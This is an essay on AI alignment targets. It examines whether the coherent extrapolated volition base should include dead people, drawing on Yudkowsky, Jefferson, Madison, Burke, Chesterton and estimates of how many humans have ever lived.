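# Whose values should an AI's goals be drawn from, and do people who died before it existed count?

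## The question and the ideas it depends on

Designers of a very capable AI system have to decide what it should pursue. Some proposals would have the system act on what people want, or on what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. These proposals need a rule for whose wants count. The rule has to include or exclude the dead, who make up most of the humans who have ever lived. Many of them had firm wishes about what should happen after their deaths.

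Suppose a government puts such a system in charge of its public land. One region has an old forest that its inhabitants held sacred for several centuries, and millions of them wanted it to stay standing. Their religion has died out. Most people alive today do not care what happens to the trees, and the land would suit new housing. If the system counts only the wishes of the living, it will probably clear the forest, since even a mild interest in housing would be enough when almost no one objects. If it also counts the wishes of the dead, most of the people with a view want the forest to stay.

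An AI's *alignment target* is the goal its designers intend it to pursue. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem of alignment into a technical part, how to make a system reliably act on some set of values, and a normative part, what those values should be. He doubts that the two can be fully separated. Reinforcement learning, for instance, trains a system to maximise a numerical reward, so it may be better suited to moral theories based on maximising something than to theories based on rights. But technical progress does not remove the normative question, because even if a system learns its values from examples of human conduct, somebody has to choose whose conduct goes into the data.

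### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes the alignment target that raises the question about the dead most directly. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was.

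A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. Fred lacks only a fact, but Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, has examples of the other two changes. Someone who wants revenge would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations, and someone who campaigns against green shoes would stop after realising how much of their motive was bitterness.

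So a system that consulted the dead in this sense would not simply obey what they said. A villager who wanted the forest left alone because she believed felling it would bring disease might drop that wish once she knew what causes disease. Her neighbour, who wanted his great-grandchildren to be able to walk there, might well keep his.

*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, applies this idea to a whole population and acts on what the results have in common. In outline, the system would:

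1. build a model of each person's mind, in as much detail as the later steps need;
2. use the model to estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the person they wish to be, allowing for how people would change one another's minds along the way;
3. compare the estimates and look for wishes that many people share and few strongly oppose;
4. act on those wishes and leave other matters alone.

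The third step takes into account how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. He also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer towards a particular one. Before he finished the paper, he had second thoughts and came to treat these rules as something a population might choose for itself, with no guaranteed place in the starting design. Under his original rules, the forest's dead admirers could carry a great deal of weight if the system consulted them, because they felt strongly and wanted to prevent an outcome.

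The fourth step limits what the system does. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would object to a machine turning them into paperclips, however far their wishes were extrapolated, so the system should prevent it. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the system should not interfere with those. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the system in the 2004 design is supposed to fail visibly and safely instead of guessing.

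In 2004 Yudkowsky meant CEV to be the "initial dynamic", the process that the first superintelligent system would start from and could then rewrite or replace if people's extrapolated volitions favoured something else. He no longer proposes it for a first system. The Arbital account reserves CEV for designers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated target. It recommends that a project's first such AI carry out limited tasks instead, and suggests that everyone on the project might agree to attempt CEV with their second. This is because an open-ended mission is harder to make safe than a bounded task, and even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and involves value judgements.

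### Who belongs to the extrapolation base

The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose volitions the system consults to work out the target. Yudkowsky's 2004 paper describes the base for CEV as "those billions now in existence". When he discusses what counts as an individual, he again starts from present-day humanity, and lets the majority of extrapolated volitions decide whether chimpanzees should be added in a later round.

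Yudkowsky's paper ends with questions from readers, the first of which touches on the dead. Christian Rovner asks whether the method treats the volitions of "current and historical humans" as a data set and extends the trends in it. Yudkowsky replies that he had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind. Ideally, the result would match what would happen if you were given new knowledge or spent a year thinking, or what your opinions would become after fifty more years of growing up. This answers the part about trends, but he does not say whether historical humans are among the individuals. The omission could be read either way, although the phrase "billions now in existence" suggests he meant the living.

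His later account defines the base for the standard version of CEV as everyone now alive, chiefly because that group is a *Schelling point*. A Schelling point is an option that people who need to agree can settle on because it stands out to all of them.

*Historical people* are those who died before the AI system existed, so it never influenced them while they were alive. Someone who used the system for a year and then died is not a historical person with respect to that system.

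Other writers have left open who belongs in the base. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists groups whose place in it is undecided, including people who have died, people who do not yet exist, animals and digital minds. Gabriel's paper covers many possible alignment targets and mentions CEV only in a note, so he asks more generally whether only people now alive should count, or also future people, nonhuman animals and other sentient beings. He does not mention the dead, though he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's remark that people matter equally "regardless of their temporal location". Taken literally, the remark covers past people as well as future ones, but Gabriel uses it to argue for concern about future people.

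One of the most inclusive proposals also excludes the dead. Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, objects that the standard base contains only presently existing humans. He wants to extend it to all "affectable" sentient beings, present and future. That includes squirrels and digital minds that nobody has built yet, but not people who died last century.

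Seth Baum (2020) calls the decision about whose views to include *standing*, and separates it from measurement, which is how to find out what those views are, and aggregation, which is how to combine them. Standing and measurement are easy to confuse when the people in question are dead. Someone who says that nobody can know what a fourteenth-century villager would want if she had modern knowledge is raising a problem of measurement, and could still accept that the villager has standing.

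Designers have to make all three decisions in the initial design, and Baum argues that they cannot leave them to the AI. Moret agrees and applies the point to CEV, which avoids writing particular values into the system but still specifies whose volitions to extrapolate. The plan to let living people vote on whether to include chimpanzees also starts with a group that the programmers picked.

Other approaches to value alignment share this difficulty with CEV. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that such approaches tend to combine the views of many people, often implicitly. Any method that combines views draws them from some group of people, even if its designers never discussed whom to include.

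### Being consulted and being cared about

A person is *consulted* if their volition helps set the target, and *cared about* if the target gives weight to their interests. Strictly speaking, Gabriel's question about future people and animals concerns who is cared about, because he raises it while discussing a target built on people's interests. The extrapolation base determines only who is consulted.

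Under standard CEV, animals can be protected without having a say in the AI's goals. CEV doesn't extrapolate their volitions. But most of humanity would gain very little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI, so on Arbital's account even a small minority strongly opposed to it should be enough to prevent it.

Conversely, a system could consult a group in full and still produce rules that give the group's interests no weight. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that humanity's extrapolated volitions might fall into two blocs, and that the larger, with 80% of the population, might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He conceded that CEV as he understood it did not rule this out.

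Whether a system consults dead people is also a separate question from whether they count. A system that consults only the living might find that the living, on reflection, want to respect what earlier generations held sacred, and so keep the forest. Another might consult generations of dead foresters because their judgement about woodland is worth having, even though its designers hold that nothing that happens to the forest now can be good or bad for the foresters.

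A group can be cared for without being consulted, but Moret argues that this care is insecure because it depends on the values of others. He imagines a CEV that consults only men, or only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI. Everyone else would then matter only as much as the people consulted came to care about them, and there is a real chance that this would be too little. He uses the comparison to argue for consulting animals and digital minds. It applies only partly to the dead, because his main concern is suffering, which women neglected by a men-only CEV could experience but the dead cannot. An argument for consulting the dead has to appeal to something else, such as fairness or a kind of interest that outlasts the person.

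### Causal contact

Some arguments about the dead depend on the claim that they have no *causal contact* with the AI, meaning that neither influences the other. The AI cannot influence people who died before it existed, but they often influence the AI.

| Person | Influence from person to system | Influence from system to person |
|---|---|---|
| A living user | Yes, through requests and perhaps through data that trains later versions | Yes, through its answers and actions |
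| A member of an isolated people alive today | Little or none | Possible, since its actions could reach them |
| A dead author whose books are in the training text | Yes, through the books | None |
| A member of an isolated people that died out long ago and left no writings or descendants | None that anyone could trace | None |

The last column is empty for all historical people, by definition. The middle column varies widely among them. Many influenced the system through what they wrote or invented, or by having descendants who built it. Arbital's passage on the dead acknowledges this and gives the mathematician I. J. Good as an example.

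The entry "None that anyone could trace" is deliberately cautious. Yudkowsky remarks that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might have a huge effect on what becomes of humanity, since small events can have large consequences. By that standard, almost everyone who ever lived near other people has probably influenced every AI system, so this kind of influence would distinguish hardly anyone. A rule based on a person's influence on the system therefore needs a definition of which influence counts. One candidate is the ability to affect whether the AI came to exist.

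If an AI builds a model of a dead villager from parish records, she influences the AI through those records, not the other way around. If it cuts down the forest she loved, it changes something she cared about but doesn't change anything she experienced. Whether that counts as doing something to her depends on whether the dead have interests, which is a separate question from whether the AI can influence them.

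The fact that the dead cannot be influenced does not by itself show that the living owe them nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, the living may be under moral constraints in how they act towards people of the remote past, even though power between generations works very differently from the shifting power among contemporaries. A rule for the extrapolation base could still make influence the test, but its direction would then matter. If people count because they influenced the AI, the dead author is included and the vanished people are excluded. If people count because the AI influences them, both are excluded, and the isolated people alive today are included, although they have contributed nothing to the AI and may never have heard of it.

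## The view that only living people should be consulted

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defends CEV's standard base of living people against readers who ask why the system should not extrapolate dead humans too. He first concedes that two arguments he uses against other candidates don't work against the dead. The first is that they had no part in the project. That is true of animals but not of all dead humans, since I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine that could design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion", an idea Yudkowsky's work builds on. The second is that their wishes might be too alien. Yudkowsky fears this of extrapolated animals and of intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, many of whom might want things as strange to us as what a parasitic wasp would want. He thinks the wishes of dead humans are less likely to be alien than those of either group.

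His remaining case has four premises:

1. "The people who are still alive" is a simple and obvious Schelling point.
2. That group takes in everyone who is part of the current political process.
3. The dead cannot object. His example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and later campaigned for arms control. If the designers leave Szilard out, he will not "rise from the grave and rebuke us".
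4. If it would be fair to include Szilard, a supermajority of living people's extrapolated volitions can add him later.

The first three reasons concern preventing a fight over the AI. In 2004, one of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to give "modern-day humans" no motive to struggle over the design, and the later account explains how a shared base helps. Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and Bob wants it to follow his. Nobody has computed either one, so Alice can win Carol's support only by persuading her that Alice's volition will turn out to be closer than Bob's to Carol's own. If Carol believed that, they might as well agree to extrapolate everybody's. Because Szilard is dead, nobody needs his agreement to build the system, and he cannot start a rival project. Yudkowsky makes the same point about intelligent beings on other planets, who are not here to protest and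 "withdraw political support".

The fourth premise depends on the others. Yudkowsky notes, when discussing animals, that this kind of reply would also justify consulting far fewer people. If it were enough that the people consulted could choose to include others, the project's staff could consult only themselves and trust their extrapolated volitions to include the rest of humanity. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to include every living person from the start, which the political premises are meant to provide.

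The political case for consulting only living people fits that group only roughly. A donor who pays for the project and dies a month before the system runs was part of the political process, but her values are still excluded. Yudkowsky's proposal might give her a different role. He worries that most of humanity might turn out to be selfish even on reflection, so he suggests that the system also extrapolate the project's contributors, weighted by their contribution, and let them accept or reject what everyone's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) produced. If they reject it, the system tries again with all living humans, discarding whatever parts of them would ignore other people's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject that too, the system shuts down. Yudkowsky does not say that contributors must be alive. If dead contributors count, Good would help decide whether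 to approve an outcome he had no part in producing.

### People who cannot protest

Babies, like dead people such as Szilard, cannot withdraw political support. Yudkowsky raises this problem himself, naming three groups that have no say in politics but belong to his base, the people whose values the AI would draw on: very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and cryonics patients (people frozen after legal death in the hope that later medicine can revive them). If the inability to protest is a reason to leave out the dead, it seems to be a reason to leave out these groups too.

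He replies that ignoring powerless living people seems much more like being a "jerk" than ignoring powerless dead people. He adds that the powerless living will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple.

| Person | Can object now | Will live in the future the AI shapes | Has living relatives who might object | In the standard base |
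|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voter | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A baby | No | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A member of an uncontacted tribe | No | Yes | Mostly within the tribe | Yes |
| A retrievable cryonics patient | No | Yes, if someone revives them | Often | Yes |
| A child born ten years after the system starts | No | Yes | Yes, the future parents | No |
| Leo Szilard | No | No | Possibly | No |

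The reply about relatives does little to distinguish the dead from living people who have no power. An uncontacted tribe's relatives have not heard of the project either, while Szilard's family could write to a newspaper about his exclusion. Under this reply, dead people get as much protection as the living are prepared to demand for them. The people who held the forest sacred would get none, because their religion has no followers left.

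The reply about presence is better. A baby left out of the base would have to live under rules made without regard to what she would want, which seems unfair whether or not she can complain. Szilard is dead, so he will not have to live under those rules. But a child born ten years after the system starts will live with the result for longer than most of today's adults, and she is excluded from the base while a patient with a week to live is included. Anyone who takes presence as the test should therefore follow Moret and consult future beings as well.

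The first reply restates the conclusion as an intuition. Readers who already think death weakens a person's claim will accept it, but those brought up to stay loyal to their ancestors probably won't, and they are among the people who have to agree to the choice of whose values are used.

Yudkowsky also cannot separate the living from the dead by how well they understand the choice. In the 2004 paper, Fred, the man with the two boxes, reappears as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence. He would need years of teaching before he could say what an AI's code should look like. Yudkowsky argues that Fred still has wishes that apply to it, since he would not want a machine to cover the solar system in paperclips. A fourteenth-century villager is in much the same position. Babies are a harder case. Yudkowsky suspected that a baby's volition, extrapolated on its own, might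 lack the complexity to want what adults would regard as rescue, because the idea that a baby should grow up into an ordinary human being is in the parents' minds, not the baby's.

So the replies remove the contradiction if Yudkowsky stops treating the power to protest as a qualification. He can include the baby and exclude Szilard because the baby has to live with the outcome and because "everyone alive" is an easy line to agree on. He has to rely mostly on the second reason, since the unborn will also have to live with the outcome. The line also needs a small adjustment for cryonics patients, who are legally dead, though nobody knows which of them a future technology could bring back.

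### Whether "everyone alive" stands out

A comment beneath the Arbital page denies that the line is as obvious as this. The commenter imagines five people, each with a rule for dividing up influence:

- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature that a system could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants weight to follow people's current influence in the world.
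- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for all humans who have ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

The commenter adds that these are a tiny fraction of the plausible rules, and that none is a Schelling point so strong that "you can't argue for one of the others". People might argue because different rules suit different people, as they do Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, who can each state their preferred rule without mentioning their own name. Yudkowsky's 2004 answer to a man who thinks he should own the world is to remove the speaker's name and ask what general policy is left. This test rules out "obey me" but not Dennis's rule, which a member of a faith with few living followers and a great many dead ones could propose in general terms.

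The commenter then argues that if the aim is to stop people fighting over AI, the natural approach would be to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal votes would not do this, because they would sharply reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. If someone who wanted to behave decently became dictator of the world tomorrow, they could divide all resources equally among the living or leave things as they are, and people would have fair objections to both. A powerful AI might make everyone rich, but that would not help much. It would satisfy people who only want happy, normal lives, but many people also care about what happens in the world at large, and their wishes compete for the same resources. The posted reply refers the commenter to two new sections of the page but predicts that the commenter will not find them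 satisfying.

The commenter's argument does not support counting the dead. A rule that satisfies only the people who could wreck the agreement gives nothing to Szilard, babies or uncontacted tribes, none of whom could. But the comment does show that Yudkowsky's equal vote was never purely a bargain. He gives a baby the same weight as an investor because he thinks it fair. If fairness is a reason to include people, he needs a reason based on fairness, rather than the fact that Szilard will not complain, to exclude the dead.

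Consulting only the living still has some merit as a practical starting point. It requires no historical research and no theory about the dead, so people who disagree about fairness can settle on it more easily than on Dennis's rule, even if it isn't obvious. How much that matters depends on whether they would otherwise fail to agree at all.

### The argument that the dead have no right to govern

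Thomas Jefferson gave an older political argument for consulting only the living in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a thing and enjoy what it produces without owning it. Jefferson argued that a man's claim on his land ends when he dies, and that if he could load the land with debts his successors had to pay for ever, the earth would belong to the dead.

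Jefferson thought a generation's decisions could bind people only until most of the adults who made them had died. He calculated how long that would take from a table of ages at death by the French naturalist Buffon, imagining a society in which the same number of people were born every year and died at the ages in the table. Half of the people over 21 at any given time would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. Enforcing a public debt, a law or a constitution for longer than that was, in his view, an act of force and not of right.

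He also considered the reply that later generations can repeal whatever they dislike. He thought the power of repeal was no substitute for an expiry date, because every government obstructs the will of the majority to some degree. Representation is unequal, factions capture assemblies and bribery corrupts them, so a bad law can outlast the majority that wanted it.

Madison replied in February 1790. He objected on practical grounds that a government that lapsed every 19 years would lose the respect that age gives it, encourage factions and risk an interval with no government. He also disputed the principle, writing that nature gave the living the earth only in its natural state, and that the improvements made by the dead place an obligation on those who benefit from them. The living meet that obligation by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. He added that a country may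 borrow mainly for its descendants, as the United States had arguably done to win its independence, and it seemed fair that the descendants should help repay the loan.

Madison's point applies better to Good than to most of the dead. People who build on his work have benefited from it, and perhaps they owe him something. But unlike a lender, who states terms, Good set no condition about whom a future AI should consult. It is hard to see how a debt of that kind would entitle him to a vote. The case for the villager would be even harder to make, unless somebody could say what she had contributed.

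Thomas Paine took Jefferson's side in public. *Rights of Man* (1791) answers Edmund Burke, who had defended the English Parliament's promise, after the revolution of 1688, that the people and their descendants would submit to the new monarchs for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies. He did not think old laws lapsed by themselves, though. He argued that they stay in force because the living have chosen not to repeal them, and he counted that as consent, much as Madison did.

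Jefferson and Paine give a principled reason for excluding the dead, which the bargaining argument did not. But they object to the dead binding the living, and a system that consulted Szilard would give him only one voice among billions, with no power to block anything by himself. Their argument applies to the extrapolation base only if the dead as a group could outvote the living, which is possible given how many people have died.

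### Whether the past should have a veto

Yudkowsky made a similar complaint in 2004, when he asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?", and imagined Americans from 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Other white Americans would be appalled that federal law had forced every state to abolish it. Even most abolitionists would recoil from marriage between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. He adds that someone from 1800 might be just as bewildered by *The Matrix* or the dancers on MTV.

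Yudkowsky uses the example to question the judgment of people now alive, though it looks like a case against consulting the dead. He was considering whether the programmers, or a specially chosen judge, should look at the future their system predicts and stop it if they disapprove. The "past" in his question is the programmers. He expects something about any good future to horrify people today, just as our world would horrify people in 1800, so horror today is weak evidence that the future is bad. He did not rule out the check, since an unchecked mistake might be fatal.

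It would be a weak argument against consulting the dead in any case, because the Americans in it are reacting with the beliefs they actually had, while CEV would consult their extrapolated volitions. A man who opposed interracial marriage because he believed false things about black people might drop the objection once he had the facts. If extrapolation can't correct mistakes as large as his, it probably can't be trusted with ours, which would make it a poor method for the living too.

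A passage on Arbital supports including the dead more directly. Yudkowsky asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had been the ones to build a superintelligence. He says that a machine programmed with their own values would have pursued glorious deaths in battle, and that they should have used something like CEV instead, so that later generations wouldn't be stuck with Greek mistakes. This assumes that the ancient Greeks' extrapolated volitions would have been safe enough to set the world's course with nobody else in the base. Someone who accepts that can hardly object that the same volitions would be dangerous as a minority in a base full of modern people. Including the Greeks might still be unnecessary, since it would matter only where their extrapolated volitions differed from those of modern people.

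### The living as the next generation of the dead

Jefferson's rule gives living people authority over their own time, but the designers of a very capable AI may be setting its goals for much longer than that. Within a few decades most of the adults consulted will be dead, and if the system is still pursuing goals drawn from their values, those values will govern people who were never consulted.

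In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the novelist and literary scholar C. S. Lewis argued that each gain in control over nature gives some people power over others, and in particular gives earlier generations power over later ones. Eventually, in his account, one generation learns to shape human nature itself. Lewis calls the small group who would do this "conditioners", and says that the last people to live would be the most subject to their "dead hand". The conditioners' generation "resists all previous ages most successfully and dominates all subsequent ages most irresistibly". Drawing an AI's goals only from the values of living people comes close to that description, because it gives earlier people no direct say and may settle matters for everyone who comes later.

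The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on Lewis's book, also sees a resemblance between the programmers in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper and the conditioners. He does not think democracy removes the problem, because even a fully inclusive global process, if it took place within a generation or two, would involve very few people compared with the number it affected. Consulting eight billion people instead of a dozen programmers would make the choice fairer among those alive at the time, but later generations would still have no say.

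Lewis thought only an objective moral law that binds the rulers as well as the ruled could keep such power from being tyranny. He gives the example of a Roman father who teaches his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. A father who believes this is passing on what he takes to be the truth, but one who merely finds the belief useful is treating his son as a poultry-keeper treats young birds. Conditioners who believe in no moral law can only treat people in the second way.

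Carlsmith rejects this conclusion. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. Somebody diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and is glad to exist. That person has chosen which values will exist but has not rewritten the mind of anyone who already existed, and Bob has no complaint. Bob is also free in the ordinary sense, because he acts on his own reasons and nobody threatens him. His choices are no less free because someone foresaw them when creating him. Refusing to influence the future would leave later people's values to chance or to someone less scrupulous. Carlsmith still thinks people can use this power tyrannically, as a dictator would who filled the future with contented copies of himself. He wants humanity to become much wiser before it makes any irreversible choice.

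His argument answers Lewis on the shaping of people's values. It helps less with the extrapolation base, because Bob may be free in his own mind and still live under a system that ignores what he wants. Suppose the people alive in 2030 set a target that keeps a region as forest, and in 2230 everyone there would, on full reflection, prefer to build homes. Nobody has brainwashed them, but they live under the wishes of people who died long ago, which is what Jefferson objected to.

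Yudkowsky wanted to avoid that outcome. He hoped that direct voting would replace extrapolation as people became wise enough for it, and he wrote that the key decisions of his own generation should stay open to "the rethinking of future generations". Yet he guessed that humanity's extrapolated volition would produce a bill of rights in whatever system replaced the first, and that it would hold permanently, even if people later changed their minds. He would not add a bill of rights himself, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong.

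People who want to consult only the living have to say what happens to the base when its members die. They could update it, so that each generation's volitions replace the last. That is faithful to Jefferson, but nobody now alive could use the system to protect anything, such as a forest or a bill of rights, for long after their death. Or they could fix the base on the day the system starts. After a century or so, the AI would be acting almost entirely on the volitions of dead people, and defenders of the fixed base could no longer say that death ends a person's claim to be consulted. They would need another reason to count people who died after that day and ignore those who died before it.

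## The view that everyone who has ever lived should be consulted

Dennis, the old-fashioned man in the comment beneath the Arbital page, wants equal weight for all humans who have ever lived. The commenter gives no argument for this view, but Dennis could argue that defenders of a fixed base have to explain why the AI should consult people who died after a certain day and ignore people who died before it.

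### The date of death

Suppose a system starts at midnight and draws its goals from everyone then alive. Two sisters are dying in the same hospital. They have spent their lives in the same village and want the same things, including for the old forest to stay standing. One dies at ten to midnight and the other at ten past. The system will act partly on the second sister's volition for as long as it runs, but will never consult the first. Yet neither will live in the world it shapes, and its designers know as much about one as about the other.

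The start date could easily have been different, too. Population and birth figures in the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* imply that about 59 million people a year died between 2010 and 2022. At that rate, if a late delivery of chips held the project up for a day, roughly 160,000 people would drop out of the base, and a six-month delay would remove about 30 million.

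Defenders of the line can reply that every line has people just on either side of it. A voting age of 18 excludes someone whose birthday falls the day after the election, and nobody concludes that toddlers should vote. But the voting age stands in for maturity, which people acquire gradually, so those far below the line differ from those far above it. The date of death also needs to stand in for something, and the best candidate is presence in the future. Most people alive at midnight will live under the AI for decades, and the second sister is an unusual case that a simple rule gets wrong. This is a fair defence, but it faces the familiar objection that children born later will live under the AI for even longer.

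Dennis might try to extend the argument back a day at a time. If dying one day earlier makes no difference, then neither does dying the day before that, and after about 70 million steps he reaches the first humans. The chain doesn't prove much, because small differences can add up. It works only if nothing relevant changes with distance in time, and some things do. For instance, records become scarcer, which makes it harder to say what anyone would have wanted, though in Seth Baum's terms that is a problem of measurement rather than standing.

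The example of the sisters shows that the date itself cannot be the reason for excluding anyone, though some other reason connected with the date might still justify it.

### Sacrifices for posterity

A different argument starts from what past people gave up. Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard (2020), in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, consider the view that human extinction would wrong nobody if everyone alive agreed to it. They think this overlooks the dead. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

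1. Everyone alive agrees to let humanity die out. No living person has a complaint, because they all consented, and no future person will exist to have one.
2. Earlier people gave up their lives, their health or their livelihoods for the good of posterity.
3. How worthwhile such a sacrifice was depends partly on what happens afterwards.
4. Ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.
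5. Doing that to people's sacrifices wrongs the people who made them.
6. The agreement would therefore wrong somebody after all.

A simple example illustrates the third step. A doctor dies after testing a vaccine on herself, and her notes would let others finish the work. Her death helps to save people if they use the notes, but she died for very little if they throw them away, even though her life and motives are the same either way. The fifth step is harder to defend because it requires that the dead can be wronged, which some philosophers deny.

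Even if every step of the argument holds, its conclusion is mainly about honouring the dead. The doctor's successors can do right by her by finishing the vaccine, without asking what she would have thought about housing policy. Designers could satisfy the whole argument by giving the AI a goal that keeps humanity going and puts its inheritance to good use. They wouldn't need to extrapolate any dead person's volition.

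The argument supports consulting the dead when it is unclear what would waste a sacrifice. For example, one generation might go hungry to build sea walls so that their descendants can stay in a coastal town. If the sea later rises and the descendants want to move inland, whether leaving would waste the sacrifice depends on whether the builders cared more about the town or the people in it. Their extrapolated volitions might show which. But this gives the builders a say only about the sea walls, not about everything the AI does, and many of them would probably want their descendants to decide, since people who make sacrifices for posterity often want posterity to have choices.

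The argument from sacrifice also covers the wrong set of people. A child who died at two sacrificed nothing for anyone. An enslaved labourer who was forced to carry stones for the wall made no sacrifice in the relevant sense either, because his owner took the work from him. Yet it would be strange if he had a weaker claim to be consulted than a citizen who volunteered. James Madison thought the living owed a debt for the improvements they inherited, but that debt would be owed to the labourer and not to the child.

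### A partnership with the dead

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), which Paine answered in *Rights of Man*, Edmund Burke gave an argument that applies to past generations whether or not they made sacrifices. He accepted that society was a contract, but unlike merchants who agree to trade coffee or tobacco, the parties could not dissolve it when it stopped suiting them. He called it a partnership in science, art and virtue. Since no single generation could achieve those ends, the partnership had to include the dead and the unborn as well as the living. He thought the living held their inheritance temporarily and had no right to waste it.

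An AI that sets humanity's long-term course would take over the work of such a partnership. If the living alone choose its goals, one group of partners has decided for the others without asking them. This is probably the most natural argument from Burke's view to consulting the dead, but he might not have accepted it. A trustee has to look after the beneficiaries' interests but doesn't necessarily have to poll them. Burke also had little respect for settling questions by numbers. In the same book, he mocked the idea that twenty-four million people should prevail over two hundred thousand, as though a constitution were a problem in arithmetic.

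In *Orthodoxy* (1908), the English writer G. K. Chesterton described tradition as "the democracy of the dead". Democrats object when someone loses their vote through an accident of birth, and he thought they should object just as much when the accident is death. Otherwise, he argued, power belongs to a small oligarchy of people who happen to be alive.

Chesterton didn't think the dead were always right. He wanted them to have a vote, but they could still be outvoted. *The Ethics of Elfland*, the chapter that contains the phrase "democracy of the dead", begins with old men who told him as a boy that he would outgrow his ideals. Those men had died by the time he wrote it, and he says they were telling lies.

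In Chesterton's version, however, the dead vote only through customs that the living still keep. The religion that protected the forest has died out, so its followers would get no vote. Extrapolation would go further, because it could consult people whose customs have vanished. It would also let people change their minds, whereas a custom can continue long after the person who started it would have given it up.

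The idea of a partnership is older and more widespread than English conservatism. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Narrowing Circle* quotes the political scientist Francis Fukuyama on societies in which land belonged to a line of descent. A Nigerian chief early in the twentieth century described the owners as "a vast family of which many are dead, few are living", with countless members still unborn. Ancestral tombs also tied Greek and Roman families to particular land. The living could use such land but generally couldn't sell it. Jefferson used the same legal idea, usufruct, to argue that the dead have no claim.

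### Whether modern morality has dropped the dead

Gwern's essay argues that a popular account of moral progress, in which people's concern expands from the family to the nation, then to all humanity and to animals, leaves out everything that people have stopped caring about. His main example is gods, and another is ancestors. We neglect our ancestors' graves, sell the family estate when the market looks good and often can't name our great-grandparents. People once endowed perpetual masses or eternal flames, but modern law forbids many arrangements meant to last for ever. Europeans dug up Egyptian mummies by the thousand and burned them as fuel or ground them into paint. Gwern suggests that the dead may never have been worse off than they are now.

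He also explains why such a loss is hard to notice. People who have stopped caring about something tend to think that it never mattered, or never existed, so they don't see its removal as a change in morality. If he is right, a survey of present-day opinion is poor evidence against consulting the dead, because the people surveyed would be those who had stopped caring about them.

But some of the change may come from correcting factual errors. Gwern himself quotes C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing in them, and that nobody is humane for putting away his mousetraps when he thinks there are no mice. The same could be true of ancestors. In parts of the ancient Near East, people gave the dead food and water through tubes in their burial places. Someone who learned that the dead do not eat would have no reason to continue and would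 no longer wish to be fed after his own death, so his extrapolated volition would agree with modern practice.

Other changes are harder to explain in this way. A woman who leaves her savings to maintain a footpath forever need not believe that she will be there to enjoy it. If a later generation sells the path, it isn't because they have learned a fact about death that she didn't know. Gwern's claim is strongest in cases like this.

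Even then, it doesn't show that the old circle was right. In an online discussion, *the ever expanding moral circle*, one commenter accepts that people can widen their concern but says that, by definition, they have no obligation to do so. On that view, neither ancestors nor almost anyone else could complain about being left out. The chief executive who programs an AI with only his own values could say that everyone else was outside his circle. Those who find that unacceptable need a reason to include people that doesn't depend on whether the powerful already care about them, and they then have to ask whether that reason applies to the dead.

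### How the numbers work out

If everyone who has ever lived had an equal vote, the dead would have almost 14 votes for every one held by the living. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom 7.96 billion were then alive.

The estimate involves a lot of guesswork, because no population data exist for more than 99% of the human past. PRB starts with two people in 190,000 BCE, assumes steady growth between a series of dates, and applies a birth rate to each period. For everything up to 1 CE it uses 80 births a year for every 1,000 people, roughly double what counts as a high birth rate today. About 55 billion births, nearly half the total, fall in that period. PRB suspects that its method underestimates the total.

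Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* shows how much the estimated total depends on the method used. One calculation, using older data and a starting date of 50,000 BCE, gives slightly more than 93 billion. A simpler calculation from the same data, by a group of German school pupils, gives more than 140 billion. With 8.2 billion people now alive, the living would be about 6% to 9% of everyone who has ever lived.

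The range makes little difference to a vote. Take a proposal that 90% of the living and 40% of the dead support, and suppose the living are 7% of everyone:

- the living contribute 90% of 7%, which is 6.3%;
- the dead contribute 40% of 93%, which is 37.2%;
- total support is 43.5%, so the proposal fails.

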